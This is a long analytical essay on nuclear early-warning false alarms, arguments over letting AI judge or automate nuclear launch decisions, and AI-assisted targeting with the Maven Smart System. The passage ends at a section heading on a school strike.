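In 1979 American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors. They held another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Two alarms that year led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage is a missile attack conference, which includes the president and had never been called when Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980.

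One of the two threat assessment conferences concerned a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The other took place on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

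The attack was a simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) instead point to software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

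The best-known story from that night needs some caution. Robert Gates, later a CIA director, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200, and was a minute from phoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Gates was not there and heard this from Brzezinski, and he also repeats the story of the tape.

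The programmers had meant the data to resemble an attack, so studying the pattern on the screen carefully could not have exposed the error. It came to light through the other sensors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, radar sites told the warning centre that they saw no missiles, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed any either. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

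The political situation also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes tension between the two countries as low, which made the staff sceptical from the start. Tension was low only compared with a crisis, since relations had worsened over the previous year, according to the National Security Archive. On the illustrative numbers, the chance of attack is about 1 in 10,000 if one alarm sounds on an ordinary night and an independent sensor then detects nothing. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that officials might have launched the bombers, or done something more dangerous, if the alarm had come during serious tension or a Soviet missile test.

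### The failed chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched ones.

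A 46-cent chip in the equipment that packaged NORAD's messages caused the false alarm. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The first reason came from checking the data against their source, and the second required some idea of how a real attack would unfold. The third depended on people in separate places comparing their screens, so an officer alone with one display would not have had it.

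The bombers got ready before any of this reasoning took place, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack. SAC later told its officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

Engineers found the fault by running the system in the same configuration until the error returned. It did so on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD had been unable to see the messages it was sending, so it added a display of them and changed the format of the line check. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, NORAD also moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, to prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

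Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part, and that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. They were less comfortable about the confusion that followed, and asked whether the controllers, who had recognised the bad data, could have dealt with a real attack just afterwards.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, the Russian radar station at Olenegorsk correctly detected a rocket launched off the northern coast of Norway. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's altitude and range closely resembled those of an American Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. It was actually carrying instruments to study the northern lights.

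Russian officers had reason to worry about even a lone missile, because they knew of a possible American plan to begin a war by exploding one warhead high in the air to blind the radars. Petrov's rule about small attacks would have given the right answer here too, but it did not account for that danger.

The rocket's course soon showed that it was not an attack on Russia, since it was heading towards the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen. Russian satellites were also watching the American missile fields around the clock, and President Yeltsin could probably see that no mass attack was under way, according to the Nuclear Museum. Norway had told more than 30 countries about the launch, including Russia, but the notice, which would have been the most useful piece of context, never reached the radar crew. One Russian account adds that the notice gave the place of the launch but not the time, which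 depended on the weather.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports differing views of how dangerous the launch was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, and Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, and he rates the incident 3 out of 10 for seriousness. His view fits the Soviet and Russian practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Yeltsin also had a reason to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons, because the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak.

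### Whether a machine could learn this

Software can learn to recognise missiles from the armed forces' many recordings of them, but it has no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to learn from because none has ever happened.

Engineers can estimate two of the inputs to Bayes' rule, the false-alarm rate from logs and the detection rate from test launches, but they have no such source for the third, the prior probability of an attack. The United States completed its first missile-warning radars in 1961, and the roughly 24,000 days since then have passed without an attack. If the daily risk had been constant, that record would be consistent, by the usual 95 percent standard, with any value from zero to about 1 in 8,000. For the sensor in the example, the probability of an attack after a single alarm could then be anywhere from almost zero to 11 percent. The prior during a crisis is even harder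 to estimate because there have been so few crises.

Simulated attacks are the obvious substitute for real ones as training data, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can generate synthetic data. But a simulation reflects its designers' ideas about how an attack would begin. In November 1979, a program trained on simulated attacks would probably have been very confident that a real attack was under way, because the data on the screens that night came from a simulation.

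Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes training AI on past false alerts. These are few, and their causes have little in common: a falling rocket body, a test program, a faulty chip, sunlight, a notice that went astray. A program trained only on false alerts would also learn that every alarm is false. The old alarms would be more useful as tests. For example, engineers could run a new system on the data from June 1980 and see whether it rated the alarm as doubtful, and why.

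An enemy makes the problem harder. McDonnell and colleagues list both poor training data and hostile action against AI systems among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk. The false-alarm rates in the example describe random accidents, but an enemy can choose the moment and can try to deceive two sensors at once so that they seem to confirm each other. It could also make a real attack look like a malfunction. Hart and Goldwater's worry about an attack that follows stray data applies here, because an enemy could cause false alarms before a real attack. A program that gives a sensor less weight after each false alarm would be easy to mislead in this way, although a tired crew would be too.

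Some of the knowledge needed to judge an alarm never enters the system. In 1979 the decisive fact was that someone was testing software on the same computers, and in 1995 it was a letter giving notice of a launch. Engineers can add the missing item to the inputs after each incident, so a modern system could read launch notices and test schedules. It is much harder to predict which fact will be decisive in the next alarm. A duty officer has the same difficulty but can telephone someone and ask an open question, which is how SAC learned in 1980 that NORAD had seen no missiles.

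Several of these objections apply to people too. No duty officer has seen a nuclear attack, and an officer's prior is also a guess. Officers compensate by reasoning about motives and how a war would start. A language model could do the same using what people have written on the subject, though how well depends on how such models behave in simulated crises.

AI could also check far more context than an officer can. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". In response, Sankaran proposes an algorithm that searches beyond the sensors for evidence that the alarm is false. In June 1980 such a program could have detected within seconds that the reports of missiles were all coming through NORAD's message circuit and none directly from a satellite or radar. The Defense Innovation Unit's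 demand for a record of where each piece of data came from would help, because the record would show when two apparent confirmations have the same source. In 1995 a program with access to diplomatic mail might have found the Norwegian notice before the radar crew finished its first phone call.

AI could plausibly reduce false alarms at this last step, but nobody has shown that it does. The 80 percent reduction in the Space Force trial was in false tracks, most of which no one would have mistaken for a nuclear attack.

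A system that combines sensor data with political intelligence can also lead an officer to count a crisis twice. Suppose the software takes account of a crisis by setting the prior probability of attack at 1 in 100, then reports a 91 percent chance of attack after a single alarm. An officer who thinks that figure reflects only the sensor data may adjust for the crisis again. If that raises the odds another thousandfold, the officer will put the chance of attack at about 99.99 percent on the basis of one alarm. The software could prevent this by giving one number for how strongly the sensor data point to an attack and another for the prior probability, which the officer could then dispute.

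## How much time a warning leaves, and the argument that machines must decide alone

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh a response, and other estimates run up to about seven. Some argue from these estimates that only a machine could judge a nuclear warning in time. How much a machine would help depends on what takes up the rest of the half hour.

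### Half an hour, step by step

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and former Minuteman launch officer, listed the steps from a Russian launch to an American response. The table follows his list and adds an upper limit on the time faster computers could save, since no step can be shortened by more than its own length.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Most that faster computers could save |
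|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The rocket climbs and a satellite detects its exhaust | Almost nothing |
| 1–4 | Warning crews assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | 3 minutes |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers get the president and any advisers they can reach onto a call | Little, because people have to answer |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president | Under 1 minute |
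| 10–17 | The president deliberates, and radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 | None, unless a machine replaces the president |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and gives an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends the order | Up to 3 minutes |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | Up to 2 minutes |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos | None |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | None |

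The warning crews take three minutes to assess the alarm, so automating their work perfectly would save at most three minutes. The real saving would be smaller, since early warning already relies heavily on automation (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019) and Sankaran expects AI to add only incremental speed.

Three more minutes would still be a large proportional gain, giving the president ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the extra minutes would come before the radars had detected anything. Wright and Fetter (2026) write in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* that current American doctrine allows silo missiles to be launched on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Software cannot make a missile cross a radar's horizon sooner, so however quickly the crews work, the president has between two and seven minutes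 from radar detection to the deadline at minute 17. The lower figure is close to Lewis's estimate.

Sending the orders faster would help more, because it would give the president a later deadline. If software cut the time between the president's choice and the first launch from five minutes to one, the president could wait until minute 21 to decide. But some of that time would come from removing the crews who check the order, and those crews are also a safeguard.

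Getting people onto the call takes five minutes, the longest delay before the president begins deliberating. Blair writes that senior advisers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sometimes fail to join in time, in exercises and in real events. Software can place all the calls at once, but it can't ensure that people answer.

### Submarines and shorter flights

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, put the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at about 15 minutes. Blair's steps barely fit into that time. A satellite detects the launch at minute 1, the crews report at minute 4, the president is on the line by minute 9, and the briefing ends at minute 10. If the president gave the order then, the first American missile would leave its silo at minute 15, as the incoming warheads landed. To launch all the silo missiles before then, the president would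 have to decide at minute 5. Even if assessment were instant, the briefing would not end until minute 7.

Sankaran puts the shortest missile flights at eight minutes. Detecting the launch and firing the silo missiles would take six of those minutes, leaving two for every other step. But the silos lie far inland, so the shortest flights endanger Washington and its leaders more than the silo missiles.

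Land-based missiles can also arrive sooner. Wright and Fetter calculate that a missile from Vypolzovo, the Russian missile field closest to Washington, would take about 30 minutes to reach the city on the most energy-efficient path. On a flatter path, or depressed trajectory, it would take about 21 minutes and could carry 80 percent as much payload. If the missile put its warhead into a very low orbit and then braked it over the target, the flight would take 18.5 minutes, but the payload would fall to 45 percent, including the braking rocket. No country has deployed such an orbital weapon since the 1980s, though China tested a similar weapon in 2021.

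An orbital attack would also delay independent confirmation. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radars detect the weapon at minute 15 and it explodes at minute 20. They judge that the United States would still have time to respond, but they worry more about a weapon disguised as a satellite, which would give only a few minutes' warning once it began to descend. Five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, might be enough to kill the leadership and destroy the main command posts before anyone could order retaliation.

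### What hypersonic weapons change

Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, appear in almost every version of the speed argument, but over intercontinental distances they are slower than the fastest ballistic missiles. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) simulated a glider, which coasts through the upper atmosphere to its target after a rocket accelerates it. They based the glider on an American test vehicle and compared it with a ballistic missile on the same booster.

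The glider takes a shorter route because it does not arc high into space, but the air slows it down. If it begins to glide at 6 kilometres per second, it loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. It therefore arrives later than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory. The air also heats its surface to thousands of degrees, so existing infrared satellites could detect it for most of its flight.

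Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered throughout its flight, might strike six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so such an attack would come from close by. Submarines have posed that kind of threat for decades.

Gliders do make an attack harder to confirm and interpret. Breaking Defense (2021) notes that they manoeuvre more than ballistic missiles, which makes them harder to track and shoot down. Their targets are also hard to predict. They fly low, too, which delays detection by radar. Wright and Fetter say that early-warning radars can detect a warhead on a normal ballistic path from 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres away. Geometry implies that a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres comes over the horizon only about 800 kilometres away, and at 3 kilometres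 per second it covers that distance in under five minutes. Satellites would still report the launch just as quickly, but radar confirmation might come too late to use. Placing radars further forward could help with this delay in a way that faster software could not.

### The speed argument

Put as premises, the argument that machines must judge alone runs as follows:

1. Nuclear threats develop faster than people can review them.
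2. A judgement that comes too late is useless.
3. Therefore AI alone must judge.

Lawless and colleagues asked in 2019 whether machines might have to decide alone, without claiming that they already had to. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that adversaries might use AI to speed up cyberattacks and targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

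Both premises are true of some missile defence. A ship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is about 30 kilometres away. If the missile travels at a kilometre per second, the ship has half a minute to identify and intercept it, and an interceptor fired too late will miss. Defences against long-range missiles have more time. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) reports a contractor's estimate that the boost and ascent phase lasts about five minutes, followed by about 15 minutes in which to intercept the warheads in space. A person could review a target in those 15 minutes, but could hardly do so in the half minute a ship might have.

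### Whether people are too slow

Nuclear warning is slower than that, and people have kept up with it so far. Petrov reported within about ten minutes that his alarm was false, and American officers correctly judged warnings to be false within minutes in 1979 and 1980. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, found that officials had correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision.

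But those alarms came in peacetime, when the other sensors were working and someone could phone a radar site. Chambers and colleagues warn that a conventional war might damage or destroy the sensors before any nuclear attack, making the situation much harder to understand. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, add that crews now have to compare a warning with ever more radar and intelligence data while considering more than one major nuclear rival. They expect machine learning to relieve some of that pressure.

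The time pressure comes mainly from the sensor data, which can change from second to second. Political context usually changes over hours or days, so people can judge much of it before any alarm sounds. During the Cold War, American watch teams tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, so an officer who received a warning could compare it with normal activity. Chambers and colleagues say this practice has since declined. If people now seem too slow to judge context in seven minutes, one reason may be that fewer of them study it beforehand.

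The first premise is therefore weak for a land-based missile attack in peacetime and stronger for one during a war. It is strongest for a weapon disguised as a satellite, which could leave no time even to reach the president.

### Where the deadline comes from

Whether a human judgement would come too late, as the second premise claims, depends on which weapons it concerns. In Blair's timeline, the decision must be made by minute 17 for the American silo missiles to escape before Russian warheads reach them. That deadline does not apply to the rest of the American force. Submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first warheads have landed, and bombers begin their attacks eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

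Chambers and colleagues attribute the pressure to decide quickly mainly to missiles in silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if they have enough warning, but missiles in silos are fixed targets. A small attack on the silos would create little urgency because hundreds of missiles would remain. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. Several administrations have kept the option of launch under attack, but their policy has been not to rely on it.

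According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when it feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its silo missiles and command posts. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of those missiles would probably survive a first strike. If that is right, even the risk to the silo missiles gives the president less reason to hurry than the policy assumes.

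According to a history by the National Security Archive (2019), the physicist Richard Garwin saw launch on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the Washington Post. Chambers and colleagues agree with Garwin that the option is worth keeping, because an attacker who thinks the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive has less to gain from striking first. Their argument requires Russia to believe that the United States might launch in time, but it does not require a president, let alone a machine, to launch in response to any particular warning.

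An attack on the leadership is a harder case, because a surviving submarine is of little use if nobody with authority can order it to fire. Chambers and colleagues call this the most worrying threat in terms of decision time. Here the enemy's weapons do set the deadline, rather than a choice about silos. But the aim is to ensure that someone can give the order later, which a country can do with successors, airborne command posts and communications that survive an attack. Falcone and colleagues suggest letting the president give a delayed order that could still be cancelled. None of these measures requires a machine to decide within minutes whether a warning is real.

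The two possible mistakes also differ in how much lateness matters. If the president waits and the attack is real, the country may lose many of its silo missiles, but it can still retaliate. If the president fires and the alarm is false, discovering the error later cannot help because, as Lewis notes, the order cannot be countermanded. The second premise is therefore true of a judgement that comes after the president has launched the missiles, but mostly false of one that comes after the deadline for launch under attack.

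### Whether a machine should then judge alone

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Leaders who cannot judge a warning in time could decide not to act on warnings, which was Soviet policy by Podvig's account. Anyone arguing that a machine should judge alone would also have to show that it would judge well enough, which is hard to do for such rare events.

Suppose a machine judged 78 possible threats a year, the number American duty officers discussed in 1979, and wrongly confirmed an attack in one case in 100,000. The chance of at least one false confirmation in fifty years would be about 4 percent. To show an error rate that low with 95 percent confidence, engineers would have to run the machine through about 300,000 realistic alarms without a mistake.

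Human crews could not pass that test either. Their clean record covers a few thousand cases at most, too few to rule out an error rate many times higher. But a crew's mistaken warning still goes to a commander and a president, either of whom may doubt it, while nobody reviews the judgement of a machine that decides alone.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that judged context in roughly this sense by assessing the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. Its biased output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. The program ran on information gathered over months, so more speed would not have helped.

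Many specialists would therefore divide the work between software and people. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that banning AI from nuclear command altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because AI will be very useful for detection and warning. He wants the decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with the president. This leaves open how large a part software should play in assessing a warning before the president decides.

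### Who gets the saved minutes

AI's speed could also be a reason to keep people making the decision, because it could give them more time to judge. Agahi worries that analysts may not get through the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data fast enough in a crisis, and suggests that AI could sort it. The three minutes that instant assessment might save could go to the president, or to a crew checking the result.

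Rivals could cancel out the time saved by faster assessment. Moving from an ordinary ballistic path to a depressed trajectory cuts about nine minutes from the flight to Washington, three times what perfect assessment could save. The attacker loses a fifth of the payload, while the defender may have spent years building the software. Rivals could also think of a similar move that Lowther and McGiffin list as an option for the United States, which is to place missiles near an enemy's borders or coasts to shorten the enemy's warning time and push it towards arms control.

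A government could also use up the three minutes itself. If commanders know that assessment now takes seconds, they may plan for a faster launch instead of a longer discussion. The extra time is available for human judgement only if the procedure reserves it.

Two fast systems reacting to each other could be worse still. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not recover from a nuclear explosion. The comparison is loose, because trading programs act thousands of times a second and nuclear forces do not. But if both sides raised their alert levels automatically, each might read the other's move as preparation for an attack.

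For now, the American military does not seem to be hurrying to bring AI into nuclear operations. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in 2026 that this was a lower priority than using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some projects continued, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command.

### Lowther and McGiffin's American "dead hand"

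In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to American officers, made the best-known case for an automatic response. They argued that missiles had already cut warning time from hours to minutes. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would shorten it further, they said, and a president who has at most six minutes to decide might soon not have enough time.

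Lowther and McGiffin considered three ways to deal with shrinking decision time. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles by road and rail. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could put rivals under the same time pressure. They saw drawbacks in all three and offered a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. The system would itself assess the incoming attack, which is the judgement at issue here. They were tentative in places, conceding that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the shrinking time itself, whichever solution the country chose.

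They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Early in a term, the president would work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings quickly and show the president the pre-chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. The president could switch it to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy it was on. At each step where the system used AI, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the data went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

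The manual mode is easier to defend, because a president who has thought about the choices in advance is likely to choose better than one who has never practised. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. This benefit would come from the preparation, so a printed list might provide most of it.

Agreement among algorithms does not rule out error in automatic mode, because different programs given the same bad data, such as the simulated attack of November 1979, can all reach the same wrong answer. The system would also be in automatic mode during a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. The president would have judged the political situation when switching it on, and nobody would be required to judge it again when the alarm came.

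The proposal is also poorly suited to several of the weapons that Lowther and McGiffin list, which are dangerous because they are hard to detect. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast would probably go unseen for their whole flight, and a system that judges warnings instantly would not help if the sensors gave no warning. Forces that can survive a surprise attack, the first alternative on the pair's own list, would help whether or not the sensors worked. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on such forces would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership, and would require radically changing modernisation plans that already cost $494 billion over a decade. But firing faster would not stop warheads already in flight either, though it might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet launched.

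O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

### Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin took the name from Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system that they say the Soviet Union deployed in the 1980s and that experts believe Russia still operates. By most accounts its role was narrower than deciding on nuclear war, though people often cite it as proof that a state has already let a machine make that decision.

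According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. People therefore still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to launch.

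Other accounts give the machine a larger role. In their later article, Lowther and McGiffin write that if contact with the leadership is lost, special rockets launch and transmit launch codes to the nuclear forces. They mention neither the explosion sensors nor the officer. Their first article quotes a description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. The accounts may describe different stages, since a system can wait for a human decision and then act very fast. The secrecy around Perimeter makes it hard to rule out changes since then, and a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said it has been improved.

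On Schwartz and Horowitz's account, Perimeter does not support the speed argument. It required nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, and did not act on reports of missiles in flight, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. It also reduced the pressure on leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning because retaliation would still be possible if they died. It could have failed in other ways, for instance if a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications breakdown, but someone in the bunker would still have had to decide whether to launch.

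Unlike Perimeter, an American system in automatic mode would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons before they landed. Using the same name for both makes the American system sound more tested than it is.

### Automatic threats and whether people believe them

Some arguments for automation have nothing to do with speed. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A machine could be programmed to carry it out anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Handing a launch decision to a computer might make the threat believable in the same way, even if a warning left hours to think.

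Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin gave only a vague warning against NATO missile attacks or use of strike aircraft. In the second, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign of either. Some respondents read that Putin would control the launch, and others that AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO action. The members of Parliament in the third experiment read both.

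Making the nuclear threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first experiment, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat rose from 35 percent to 56 percent, and support for defying it fell from 54 percent to 45 percent. Automating the threat had a less consistent added effect when compared with a threat under Putin's control.

| Experiment | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Expectation of an accidental launch |
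|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

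The politicians' answers matter most, because politicians most resemble the people who would have to respond. They did not think an automated threat was more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 117 respondents and their answers followed a different pattern from the public's.

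Schwartz and Horowitz call automation "incredibly dangerous" and write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", which could make nuclear use more likely. They worry that a government might adopt one anyway for leverage, and say that others should prepare for this.

The automated threat in the scenario is frightening because it removes the person who might doubt the alarm. If a Russian radar mistook a flock of birds for NATO aircraft, the system would fire, even though NATO had done exactly what Putin demanded. The public respondents seem to have understood this, since they expected more accidents from the automated system.

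The experiments may also have made the threat more credible than it would be in reality. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy during a crisis that its software would fire and that nobody would stop it. It could hardly prove that it had no hidden override, and if it kept one, the enemy would still face a human decision.

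## What happens to human review in real-time conventional operations

In conventional warfare, people already check machine output at high speed. The United States used AI-enabled software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war against Iran, and one strike that day destroyed a school. Officials have traced that mistake mainly to an outdated record and people who relied on it. Whether the software's output contributed is unresolved.

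### The plan to connect sensors and forces

The Pentagon is pursuing this speed deliberately. Since 2019 it has been trying to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2. When it extended the effort to allies, it added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the term refers to a capability to which many programs contribute, not a single system.

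The Pentagon calls the scheme's three parts "sense, make sense, act". Sensors collect information, people and software work out what it means, and commanders send orders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), AI matters most in the middle part, where the Pentagon wants it to organise and analyse information with increasing speed and autonomy.

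They add that the fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. Connecting the networks could expose warning crews to errors in databases they share with conventional forces, though it does not by itself give software a role in judging a nuclear warning.

The plan is far from complete. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals for measuring progress.

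### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon has made the Maven Smart System central to this plan. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, after drones had for years recorded more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

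CSIS describes how a strike moves through the software. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone pictures and draw a box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

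Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said that they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Interpreting intentions is much closer to context judgement than marking vehicles in images is.

The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises. With roughly 20 people, the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. The comparison measured efficiency in exercises and does not show that 20 people checked targets as carefully as 2,000 had.

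Maven's supporters reply that the larger staff spent little of its time checking anything. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, that means 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts would. Even if Maven eliminated data collection, 20 people would do only a third as much. Cukor's figure was a rough remark about the work in general, but it suggests how far staff can be cut before the cut cancels out the time the software saves.

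CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but its evidence covers speed and staffing and includes no count of wrong targets. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported more than 100,000 in September 2026.

### Fourteen minutes per target

A small staff handling many targets would have little time to review each one. Suppose 20 people handle 1,000 targets a day and each works a 12-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or about 14 person-minutes per target. If two people must check each target separately, each has about seven minutes, and less after meals, briefings and handovers.

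According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped to go much faster and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. With ten of the 20 people on duty at any time, each decision would get an average of 36 seconds of one person's time.

These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine the staff of an exercise with the strikes of a real war. Far more than 20 people worked on the Iranian targets, and their work took more than one day. Fixed sites usually come from a list Central Command has compiled over decades, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

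Reviewers could also spend less time on routine targets and more on doubtful ones. If the 20 people gave 950 routine targets five minutes each, they would have more than three hours for each of the other 50. But someone would have to know which 50 were doubtful, and a school that the database lists as a military facility would probably be among the 950.

### The strike on the school in Minab

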